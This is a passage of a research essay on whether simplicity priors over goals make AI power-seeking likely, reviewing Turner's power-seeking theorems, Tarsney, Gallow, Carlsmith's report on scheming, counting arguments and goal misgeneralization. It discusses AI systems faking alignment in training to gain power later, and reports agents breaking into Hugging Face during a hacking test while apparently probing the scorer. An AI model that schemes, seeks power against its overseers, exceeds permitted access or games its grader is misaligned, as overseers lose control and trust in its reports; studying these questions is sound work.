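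Defenders of a simplicity prior could answer that an agent whose entire utility function is "maximize paperclips" doesn't care about fairness, and that adding a concern for fairness takes extra bits. But this assumes that the agent has a single short goal. People don't seem to have one, and whether training would produce AI systems with one is a separate question.

Grace gives another reason to doubt that a system will pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. A system built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a house. But it wouldn't look for new ways to tidy or try to acquire a cleaning company. The case for instrumental convergence applies to systems that consistently choose whatever best serves their goal.

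An agent that cares about people might still not care enough to leave them the Earth, depending on whether its other goals are unbounded. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, plus 10²⁰ if people keep the Earth. If it could turn the whole planet into one-gram paperclips, it would gain about 6 × 10²⁷, so its concern for people would make no difference. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". By contrast, once the agent with the button has ten guard stations, all further stations together add less than 0.001 to its expected utility. If letting people keep the Earth were worth 0.001 to it, it would stop there rather than take the planet.

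How much an agent would have to care about us to spare us also depends on how much it would give up by doing so. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the sacrifice would be small but not zero, because an AI could take both the Earth's resources and those elsewhere. It would therefore need some reason to let us keep ours. The page also warns that even an AI that can be fully satisfied might want an entire galaxy first.

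A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion. If so, even a tiny preference for or against our survival would matter more than those resources. But under a simplicity prior, a tiny concern for people may be nearly as improbable as a strong one, because most of the bits specify what people are and only a few specify how much they matter. The concern would be much more probable if the agent already had a concept of people that its utility function could use.

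Developers may be able to avoid some conflicts with an AI system if its goals are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that such goals aren't intrinsically dangerous, even if developers didn't intend them. It compares them to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone might lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. The danger is that developers might create a situation where an AI system's best way to satisfy a modest goal is to get around their control. Developers could remove that incentive by satisfying the goal themselves, but only while they can supply what the system wants more easily than it can take it.

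## What the power-seeking theorems prove about simplicity priors

We can't learn much about short goals in general by sorting eight of them by hand. Alex Turner has instead looked for theorems about how many reward functions make it best for an agent to seek power, by which he means keeping more of its future options open.

### Swapping rewards in a small tree

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can take a piece of candy now or wait. If it waits, it can choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. It keeps whichever it gets forever and maximizes its average reward per step, so only the final state matters.

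Suppose candy has a reward of 3, chocolate 2 and a hug 1. The agent should take the candy. If we swap the rewards of candy and chocolate, it should wait. The same swap makes waiting optimal for every reward function that puts candy first, and it never turns two different functions into the same one, because swapping again restores the original. Among agents that wait, the swap makes those that like chocolate best take the candy, but those that like hugs best still wait.

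Turner calls the set of all reshuffled versions of a reward function its orbit. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Candy gets the 3 in two of them, so the other four favor waiting. If the agent could choose among n things after waiting, n out of every n + 1 versions would favor waiting. For more complicated environments, Turner proves that if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, at least half of every orbit favors the larger branch. Pac-Man meets this condition, so any reward function that favors dying at once has a reshuffled version that favors staying alive.

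A commenter told Turner about a chess experiment that fits this pattern. Someone gave a chess program a random score for every position and had versions of it play each other. The version that looked further ahead consistently won, because it chose moves that left it with more legal moves later. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the best random score.

The power-seeking theorems count reshuffled versions of a reward function. To turn the count into a probability, we need to know how likely each version is, and a simplicity prior doesn't make them equally likely.

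### The bound for a simplicity prior

Let N be the total weight that a simplicity prior gives to reward functions that favor the candy, and let S be the total weight of those for which waiting is strictly better. Turner proved that

S ≥ 2⁻ᶜ N,

where c is the number of bits it takes to describe the swap and apply it. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a swap that turns every reward function favoring candy into one favoring waiting.
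2. Take the shortest program for any function R that favors candy. Adding the swap gives a program for the swapped function that is at most c bits longer.
3. The swapped function therefore has at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of R.
4. No two functions become the same one after the swap, so we can add up these weights without counting anything twice.

Reward functions that favor waiting have at least 1/1,024 of the weight of those that favor taking the candy if c = 10, and at least 1/1,048,576 if c = 20. So if the functions that favor candy have 99% of the weight, those that favor waiting have at least about 0.1% in the first case and about one in a million in the second.

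Turner expects c to be fairly small, because a short program can try every permutation of the states until it finds one that works. But this program needs a description of the environment to check each permutation, so for an environment as complicated as the real world, c could be very large unless the program for the reward function already contains that description.

The theorem rules out the possibility that only strange and complicated reward functions lead to power-seeking. For every function that avoids it, another at most c bits longer leads to it. But a similar argument works in the other direction. Swapping candy's reward with the higher of the other two turns every function that favors waiting into one that favors candy, apart from ties. At most two functions become the same one, so if the program for this swap also takes c bits, N is at least 2⁻⁽ᶜ⁺¹⁾ S. With c = 10, taking the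 candy has at least 1/2,048 of the weight of waiting. The two bounds are almost equally weak, so we can't use them to determine which side has more weight.

### How loose the bound is

Turner thinks the true weight on power-seeking is probably several orders of magnitude larger than his bound. One reason is that the proof only counts power-seeking functions made by permuting others, but a function such as "1 for chocolate, 0 otherwise" may have a short program that doesn't mention candy or a swap.

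He also points out that many different permutations would work, and each adds some weight. With 10 states there are about 3.6 million permutations, and at least half of them turn any given function into one for which seeking power is at least as good as not seeking it. But specifying one permutation takes about 22 bits, so a typical one adds only about 1 in 3.6 million to the factor. Together they might raise the factor from 2⁻ᶜ to nearly a half, ignoring ties and the instructions for applying the permutations. They can't raise it above 1, because the weights of all the permutations add up to at most 1. Permuting the functions that favor candy can therefore never show that waiting has more weight than candy.

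A commenter on a later post by Turner overlooked this when they argued that each reward function that doesn't favor some behavior has many variants that do, all only slightly more complex. They then marked the argument as wrong but still expected similar results to hold in practice.

Turner didn't claim that S is larger than N, because some universal machines might give particularly short descriptions to functions that avoid power. Suppose a machine needs 2 bits for the goal of getting candy and 12 bits each for chocolate and a hug. Candy then has a weight of 1/4 and the other two have a combined weight of 1/2,048, so the prior favors candy by 512 to 1. The invariance theorem allows another machine to reverse these odds, just as Plain and Dated gave opposite odds for two paperclip goals.

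In 2024, Turner added a note saying he no longer endorses the post with this theorem. He still considers its technical explanations correct but thinks its speculation was wrong. For example, he had hoped that similar arguments would explain why "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers, is prevalent, but nobody knows whether it is prevalent. He also now thinks that a reward function used in training isn't the goal of the system it trains. The inequality still holds, but these problems affect what we can use it for.

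### What the utility function can see

The tendency to seek power also depends on what utility is a function of. Suppose a machine first decides whether to switch off its screen, then presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. If the screen is on, one button turns it red and the other green, and the last color stays. If the screen is off, it stays dark whatever the machine presses. The table shows how many of a utility function's reshuffled versions favor leaving the screen on, assuming no ties.

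| Utility depends on | Possibilities with the screen off | Possibilities with the screen on | Versions that favor leaving it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final color | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Everything the screen shows | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Everything it shows and every button press | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

In the last row, the machine can still produce 1,024 different histories after switching the screen off, as many as with it on, because its button presses are part of the history. Neither choice therefore has an advantage. As in the earlier button example, if we draw the utility of each whole history at random, the best policy will look like random button presses.

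Turner found the same three levels in an example where an agent changes pixels in a webcam image. He concluded that a random utility function over observations might be much more dangerous in AIXI than a random reward function in an ordinary learner, because the number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with time. But an agent with a random utility function over both its observations and its actions would have no particular reason to stay switched on.

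### Ofer's action log

A commenter called Ofer thought this last result proved too much. Take any environment in which agents tend to avoid being shut down, and add a device that records every action the agent chooses but has no other effect. Each sequence of actions now leads to a different state, so if we assign rewards to states at random, the tendency disappears. Ofer found it absurd that a harmless record could make so much difference. The real world might even contain such a record already. If its laws are deterministic and reversible, we could in principle work out an agent's past actions from the present state. (Turner later noted that this removes the tendency only if the agent can observe the whole state.)

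Ofer proposed weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which would probably involve a simplicity prior. Most functions of the log are extremely complicated. For example, assigning an independent 0 or 1 to each of 1,024 sequences of button presses takes 1,024 bits.

Turner accepted that random rewards produce no tendency once the log is part of the state, but he thought this was the correct answer for that set of goals. He agreed that the goals people give to AI systems have a lot of structure, and that we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice, perhaps because of something like a simplicity prior. He doubted that simplicity alone would be enough, because it is easy to write the reward function "1 if the log starts with these actions, 0 otherwise". By contrast, it is hard to find a reward function of the ordinary game state that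 makes Pac-Man start by circling the level counterclockwise.

They also disagreed about whether the log was special, and didn't resolve it. Turner said it was, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has blown the agent up, which a security camera couldn't do. Ofer suggested imagining the agent locked in a box instead. It can still choose actions, but it can't affect anything outside, so for most purposes it might as well be dead. Ofer thought the log was a tiny part of the environment and shouldn't change which actions are best for most goals.

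For the machine with the screen, the answer depends on how much prior weight the log goals have in total. Suppose half the prior weight goes to goals about the final color, divided equally among dark, red and green. The other half goes to goals about the log, divided equally among its 2,048 possible sequences. Each log goal is then about 9.4 bits longer than a color goal, so Ofer is right that any particular one is improbable. But together the log goals have as much weight as the color goals, and half of them favor switching the screen off. The machine therefore leaves the screen on with probability 7/12, or about 58%, compared with 67% for color goals alone.

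If the log is only one of 100 equally simple things the machine might care about, and the other 99 work like the color, the probability rises to 66.5%. Ofer's argument therefore works if the log is one object among many in the language, but a language designed for describing actions could give the log a much larger share than 1 in 100.

### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved an earlier theorem (2016) that uses no permutations and no probability distribution over goals. They divide the universe into regions, assign each region a value, and define the agent's utility as the sum of these values. The agent can move resources between regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has there. The theorem concerns a region that the agent's utility function ignores, such as the one where people live.

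Suppose an agent makes paperclips outside our region, one per unit of energy, and has 100 units. It could spend 5 units on solar panels in our region and get 15 back in time to use them. It would then make 110 paperclips instead of 100, so every optimal plan uses our region. In general, the agent will act in a region it doesn't care about if it can recover everything it spends there and the extra resources let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could.

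The agent might also care somewhat about our region. It still gains overall if using the region could lower the region's own value by at most 7 paperclips' worth, but it may leave us alone if the loss could be 12. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that we can't expect powerful agents to ignore us unless their goals give them a strong reason to.

To predict anything from this, we need to know how likely an agent is to have a utility function that ignores us. A simplicity prior favors such functions because leaving people out makes them shorter, but that may not be enough for a prediction. Some of the eight short goals cover every region, and others don't need more energy. The agent also has to get back the resources it uses, which may not be possible if people resist.

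### Random desires over whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we can predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He draws the value of each possible world independently, from distributions that all have the same average and are symmetric around it. Each world includes a record of what the agent chose, as in the last row of the table.

For a single decision, this assumption predicts very little. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If there are three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best, so none has more than a 50% chance. If we also assume that the values follow identical normal distributions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are less uncertain.

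Gallow finds more of a pattern in sequential decisions. Taking the candy leads to one outcome, while waiting lets the agent choose between two, so the agent waits with probability 2/3 if the values of all three outcomes have the same distribution. The same calculation gives a 2/3 chance that an agent keeps its current desires if changing them would commit it to one outcome and keeping them would let it choose between two.

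However, the option that leaves an agent more choices can also put its survival at risk. Suppose an agent can take a safe option now or play Russian roulette, and it gets to choose again each time it survives. Most of its possible plans start with Russian roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the view that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe by default. He adds that an act can be more likely than each alternative and still be very unlikely.

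Gallow's calculations don't apply to a simplicity prior, because under such a prior the values of different worlds aren't independent. A short function such as "1 for every history with at least five left presses" assigns the same value to a huge number of histories. If we learn that one history has a value of 1, we should expect many similar ones to have it too. This could make power-seeking more or less likely than he calculated, depending on which functions are short.

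### Rankings that hold for any goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes weaker assumptions about goals. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent, but swapping them between outcomes must not change their joint probability. No range of utility functions can have zero probability, except that the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. Utility depends only on the final outcome, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

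Suppose an agent can give each of three outcomes any probability between 20% and 60%, and some resource would widen that range to between 10% and 80%. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would rather have the resource, because it could then move more probability from a worse outcome to a better one. If an option adds possibilities in only some directions, a random agent is more likely to choose it than to reject it, but isn't certain to.

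These two results don't assume that reshuffled utility functions are equally likely, so they also hold for a simplicity prior over utility functions of outcomes, provided we exclude the constant ones. Tarsney's other results compare options that overlap only after we rename the outcomes, as candy and chocolate do. Those results need the assumption, which a simplicity prior doesn't guarantee.

However, Tarsney acknowledges that real options rarely differ this simply, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no measure of power can rank all situations and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to 50%, leaving the rest at about 17% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the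 others equally should take the first option, which guarantees a good result instead of giving it an 83% chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 50% chance of success instead of 33%. So we can't say which option gives more power in a useful sense until we know how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome they want. Suppose four outcomes would otherwise be equally likely. An agent that likes only one should accept up to a 75% risk of its worst outcome in exchange for absolute power. An agent that dislikes only one should accept up to a 25% risk. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for prediction where many agents limit each other's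 power, as people do now.

### What a stronger theorem would need

None of these results proves that a simplicity prior gives more weight to seeking power than to avoiding it. Turner suspected that power-seeking would get a significant share of the weight, and Ofer thought that simplicity would restore the tendency to seek power, but both claims are conjectures.

Turner's original theorems also assume that the agent chooses the best policy and can see the whole state of a finite environment. They apply to one situation at a time, and they don't show that an agent will seek money or social influence. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption of optimal choice with a weaker one, that the agent's way of making decisions is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its target can change what it chooses. They found that many ways of making decisions have this property. Thorstad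 examines this group of theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and, by Tarsney's account, finds nothing in them that strongly supports fears of an AI catastrophe.

For simplicity priors, we can extend Turner's proof to see what is missing. Suppose that m of the outcomes available after waiting could each trade places with candy, and that no such trade makes a reward function more than b bits longer. Each trade creates a different favorite, so no function appears twice, and

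S ≥ m × 2⁻ᵇ × N.

If m = 4,096 outcomes could each replace candy by adding b = 10 bits to the utility function's description, waiting would have at least four times as much weight as taking the candy. Proving a theorem of this kind would require showing that m is larger than 2ᵇ, which is true only if many outcomes have descriptions almost as short as candy's.

Simple goals don't necessarily favor staying on just because staying on leaves an agent more options. An agent that stays switched on might be able to arrange a galaxy in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, but specifying one arrangement takes about 332 bits, so each gets very little prior weight. If "be switched off" is a short goal, all these arrangements together might have only about as much prior weight as that one goal. To prove that simple goals favor staying on, we would have to show that many of the outcomes an agent could reach by staying on are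 also simple, in a language that suits the agent.

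## Whether training gives AI systems simple goals

A simplicity prior predicts the goals of a trained system only if training produces simple goals more often than complicated ones.

Suppose we train the agent that presses a button three times by giving it a point for each left press. In training, the first coin toss always lands heads, so the agent visits only four of its seven decision points and learns to press left there. Its choices at the other three never affect its training score, so 2³ = 8 policies get a perfect score. A simplicity prior predicts "always press left". But if the training method left the choices at the unvisited points random, all eight policies would be equally likely, and that prediction would be wrong seven times out of eight.

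### Simple functions in untrained networks

Developers train most neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters so that it does better on examples. One reason to expect simple results is that random parameters tend to give simple functions even before training.

We can check this for a network with a single neuron. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each −1 or 1, and it answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and "no" otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard normal distribution, the 16 possible functions have these probabilities:

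| Kind of function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 2 | 10.8% |
| Depends on only one input | 4 | 10.8% |
| Gives one answer for a single pair of inputs and the other answer for the remaining three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the inputs are equal | 2 | 0 |

Now suppose we train the neuron on three of the four pairs of inputs, and the right answer is "yes" whenever the first input is 1. Two functions fit the examples. One copies the first input, and the other belongs to the group of eight. If training picks at random from all the parameter settings that fit, it produces the simpler function 71% of the time. (Coding the inputs as 0 and 1 would change these numbers.)

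Mingard and colleagues argued in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent does approximately this. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses their work in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. He also describes Mingard's 2021 account of evidence that random parameters tend to produce simple functions in larger networks. In one experiment, a fully connected network mapped many binary inputs to one binary output. Functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure that is low for strings that repeat themselves, had higher probabilities. Even with seven inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions, so if they were all equally likely, we would almost never draw the same one twice.

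Mingard connects this result to the Levin bound, a theorem that says the probability of a function f is at most 2^−K(f), up to a constant factor. Carlsmith suspects that the theorem has little content, though he says he hasn't looked into it in depth and that Mingard disagrees. He worries that any probability distribution provides a code in which likely functions have short descriptions. In the one-neuron network, such a code uses 3.2 bits for "copy the first input" and 4.5 bits for each function in the group of eight, regardless of which we consider simpler. He finds the experiments more informative because Lempel–Ziv complexity doesn't depend on the network.

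These experiments measure the complexity of everything a network does, which for an agent means its policy. They therefore support a simplicity prior over policies, but Demski's proposal needs one over utility functions. For example, a network that always presses left has a simple policy but may have no goal.

Carlsmith adds another reason for caution. A bias toward simple functions may help networks learn because many patterns in the world are simple. This explanation doesn't extend to goals unless there are objective moral truths, because otherwise there is no "true goal" for a network to discover. The bias might still carry over to goals, just as someone who doesn't believe in moral facts might prefer a simple moral theory out of habit.

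### How many parameters a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith distinguishes two notions of simplicity that people often conflate. Under the first, a network's algorithm is simpler if it can be written as a shorter program in a language such as Python. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion, which, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of language. Under the second, an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer parameters to run it. Carlsmith mostly uses the second notion because it involves fewer arbitrary choices and suggests why training would favor simplicity. If a network needs fewer parameters for one task, it can use the rest for other tasks that earn reward.

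He rejects a third usage, in which "simple" just means "probable". It would make the claim that training favors simple goals true by definition.

The argument that Carlsmith examines concerns "schemers", systems that behave well in training because this helps them to gain power for some other purpose. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so training can choose the simplest of a huge number of goals. A system that really wants what its developers want must have one particular goal, which might be complicated. Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how many parameters the schemer could save:

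- Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. It then uses about a million parameters per concept. Replacing honesty with a goal that takes only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or a millionth of the model's capacity.
- A schemer also has to understand honesty, or it couldn't fake it. So we should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept that the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

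The second estimate assumes that the intended goal is about average in how hard it is to pick out, but it might be no harder than a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be the more complex concept, but someone who already understands both doesn't obviously need more brainpower to pursue it. A schemer may also need extra parameters to work out when to pretend and when to stop. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

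How much saving 50 parameters matters depends on why training favors simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other work, saving 50 out of a trillion should make almost no difference. But if training follows a simplicity prior, a goal's probability is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. A goal that is 50 bits shorter is then about 10¹⁵ times as likely, however large the network is. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume roughly this relationship but doesn't take it for granted himself, so they disagree mainly about how much each bit affects a goal's probability, rather than about the number of bits.

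A strong preference for simple goals would also have strange consequences. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed model of the world. If training always found the simplest goal, a system trained only to collect gold coins could end up with that goal, even though hydrogen never mattered in its training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. In most stories about scheming, the system's goal is closer to what it was trained to do, such as getting gold things for all time.

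Perhaps that connection is closer because concepts that matter during training become easier to use as goals. This amounts to measuring simplicity in terms of the network's own learned concepts, one of the candidate languages considered earlier. But as Carlsmith points out, this explanation also makes both the intended goal and reward simpler, because both matter throughout training.

He also notes that a schemer is supposed to behave well in training so that training won't change its goal. But if training keeps simplifying goals even in systems that behave perfectly, pretending won't protect a goal that could still be simpler, so the system has less reason to pretend.

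### Counting the goals that fit

Some people argue, without mentioning simplicity, that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this argument: if we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

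Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this way of predicting what networks learn. They argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose we train a network on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of seven binary inputs. Then 2⁶⁴ functions fit all the training examples, and only one of them is right about all the others. If we count every function equally, we should expect the network to do no better than chance on new examples. Networks regularly do much better, so counting functions equally must be a bad way to predict what they learn.

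Belrose and Pope also object to imagining a trained system as a planner with a separate component that could hold any goal. If a network's goals are just patterns in its behavior, there may be no set of possible goals from which training selects, and so no goals to count or weigh.

One reply is that networks generalize well partly because people worked hard to find methods that prevent overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. People would have been right to worry about overfitting before those methods existed, and nobody yet has equally well-tested methods for preventing scheming. The reply is fair about the history, but the one-neuron network favors simple functions even before training, so some of the bias toward simplicity comes from the network's design.

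Another critic of the counting argument agreed that it is weak if it treats all goals as equally likely, and thought that vaguer versions were weak too. Defenders can instead weight each goal by the share of parameter settings that produce it. This handles the problem of overfitting, but the argument no longer shows that schemers are likely. To find out whether they are, we would need experiments on which goals networks form easily.

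### Agents that learned a nearby goal

In the best-known example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

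"Go right" is plausibly simpler for the network than "get the coin", because the agent doesn't have to recognize coins, so a simplicity prior would have favored it. However, "go right" is also a simple policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether training favors simple goals or simple habits. The bias was also easy to overcome, since agents were much more likely to go for the coin if even a small percentage of training levels had the coin in a different place.

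In a similar experiment, a network learned to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner of a maze. Before seeing any tests, Alex Turner predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right corner and look harder for cheese once there. He was right, and he used the result to criticize the assumption that training picks at random from all the goals that fit the training mazes. Those goals include "get the cheese in the training mazes and go to the bottom-left square in all others". Most of them don't lead the mouse to cheese or to the corner in a new maze, so what happened had almost no probability under that assumption.

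A simplicity prior does better, because "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" are both short. But the network didn't consistently do either. Its choices depended on how many steps away the cheese was and how close the cheese was to the corner. Turner and his coworkers considered a fairly simple utility function that might explain this:

- the mouse gets more value the closer it is to the top-right corner;
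- being on the same square as the cheese adds a fixed amount;
- later value counts for less;
- the mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

They thought this deserved a proper test but doubted that it would pass. They suspected that a shorter description would treat the network as several simple rules whose influence depends on the situation. If so, training may have produced something fairly simple that isn't a utility function.

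Agents may instead learn a utility function the same way they learn everything else. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, predicts that such a function will generalize about as well as the agent's other abilities, since both come from the same kind of network. The essay also says that a planner searching for the plan with the highest predicted utility will tend to find plans whose utility the network overestimates. For example, if the network has only seen a few hundred photographs of tidy rooms, the planner might find that an empty room scores higher than any of them.

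The essay predicts that these errors would make the agent's actions incoherent, which would limit the harm it could do. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent can coherently pursue any utility function, including a broken one. The function might come to depend on the agent's sensor readings instead of what the sensors measure. The agent would then steadily pursue high readings, which is a simpler goal than the intended one.

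### Whether language models have a compact utility function

Most of these arguments concern agents that act in an environment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether the stated preferences of language models fit a utility function. They tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The method has three steps:

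1. Show the model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
2. Repeat the question with the outcomes in the opposite order, and combine the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as indifferent.
3. Fit a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average according to a normal distribution. The probability that the model picks x over y is the probability that x's utility comes out higher.

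If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted probability of choosing x is 76%. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used a program that picked the most informative pairs to ask about.

Larger models had stronger preferences, and their answers varied less with wording and order. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Cycles made up less than 1% of all triples in the largest models, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random between each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

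Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report that some of their values are disturbing. For example, some models value themselves above people. They also changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations.

The result shows that the choices are compressible, but a simplicity prior also requires the utility function itself to be simple. Listing one preference for each pair of the 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits. If the preferences form a strict ranking, we need only about 3,770 bits, or 97% fewer, to specify which of the 500! possible rankings it is. But every ranking gives the same reduction, so a model that ranked the outcomes in a random order, and stuck to it, would look perfectly coherent even though its utility function would be no shorter than a list of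 the outcomes in that order.

To show that a model's utility function is simple, we would need a short rule that predicts where the model ranks outcomes we haven't asked about. "Prefer the outcome in which more people survive" might work for some outcomes, but it doesn't predict where the model ranks the outcome with the parrot. Mazeika and colleagues don't argue that the utilities are simple, and even suggest that models may develop values that don't follow simple rewards.

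It is also unclear whose preferences the test measures. Mazeika and colleagues think that coherence across so many outcomes counts against the view that models just repeat opinions from their training data. But a model could also become more coherent by getting better at predicting how a typical person would answer, because people mostly agree that a free holiday is better than a broken leg. The test also measures only what models say they prefer. A model that ranks outcomes consistently might still ignore the ranking when a user gives it a task, so we would need to compare its answers with its actions, for example with one of the measures of goal-directedness described earlier.

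### Training that grades outcomes

In a 2026 comment, Yudkowsky returned to Shah's argument. An agent that pays a penny for each trade from an apple to a cherry to a banana and back to an apple may still be maximizing a utility function over whole histories, like the traveler who paid $150 to end up back in San Francisco. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning grades agents on later outcomes and trading in circles gets a lower grade, so training will remove such preferences, as evolution mostly has in animals.

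A commenter replied that the argument that AI systems will be dangerous has two parts. The first is that an AI system will care about outcomes, and the second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and survival. Shah had argued only that the second part isn't enough. The commenter considered Yudkowsky's point about training a perfectly good way to support the first part, especially as developers already use a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. But that point is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't follow from a theorem about coherent preferences.

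The commenter described a class of teenagers trading stocks with play money. If they care only about making prices match their favorite numbers, such as 666, other traders can easily profit from their trades. Another participant answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to people who trade consistently. The first commenter thought this missed the point, because the disagreement is about whether AI systems will care almost entirely about outcomes.

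Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need a simplicity prior to rule out behavior that loses points in training. In the button example, giving a point for each left press reduces the 128 policies to eight, and this doesn't require measuring the length of a utility function. Shah's construction still applies to each of the eight, but we can now predict what the agent will do whenever the first toss lands heads, which we couldn't do from the construction alone.

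Choosing among the eight does need another assumption. Training doesn't penalize an agent that trades in circles only in situations that never came up. We can expect an agent to behave sensibly in those situations if networks tend to extend simple patterns to new cases, as the one-neuron network does. Without some such bias, we can infer little from graded outcomes about how an agent will behave in new situations.

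In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Yudkowsky thought agents with arbitrary preferences about their own histories would have been too incoherent to do this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This behavior fits his claim that training produces agents that are good at reaching outcomes, but it also shows why it matters which outcome they pursue. If doing the task and satisfying the scorer always earn the same points in training, grading can't distinguish between the two goals. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier for the network, and that may not be the one that looks simpler to us.

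## How inverse reinforcement learning favors simple rewards

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or observed behavior. Usually, many reward functions fit a trained agent's behavior equally well. Most methods assume that the agent is optimal or close to it, which sets aside the unknown planners that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann. These methods still need a reason to prefer one fitting reward to another, and researchers have tried several kinds of simplicity.

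### Why infer a reward at all

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend inferring an agent's reward function rather than just copying its policy, on the grounds that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ng and Stuart Russell, who proposed the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, had made the same claim.

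One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows how large the saving can be. An agent moves in four directions on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a table of its policy takes 2 bits per cell, or 32,768 bits. The grid consists of 64 square blocks, and each block has a 10% chance of containing a reward. If six blocks do, we need 64 bits to mark them and perhaps 8 bits for the size of each reward, which makes 112 bits. Even if we add 2,400 bits for a planner, as in the earlier maze, the total is about a thirteenth of the table. (As before, a short program for the policy would save just as much.)

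Abbeel and Ng also mention research on movement, where simple rewards often explain complicated behavior. For example, we can predict the path of a primate's arm fairly well by assuming that the animal minimizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

But they admit that they couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well, although they can drive. They suggest that the true reward might be "personal happiness", which is only two words in English, but nobody knows how to calculate it from the positions and speeds of cars.

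### A penalty on the size of rewards

Any such method has to exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy maximizes it. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this problem. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every other constant reward has the same problem.

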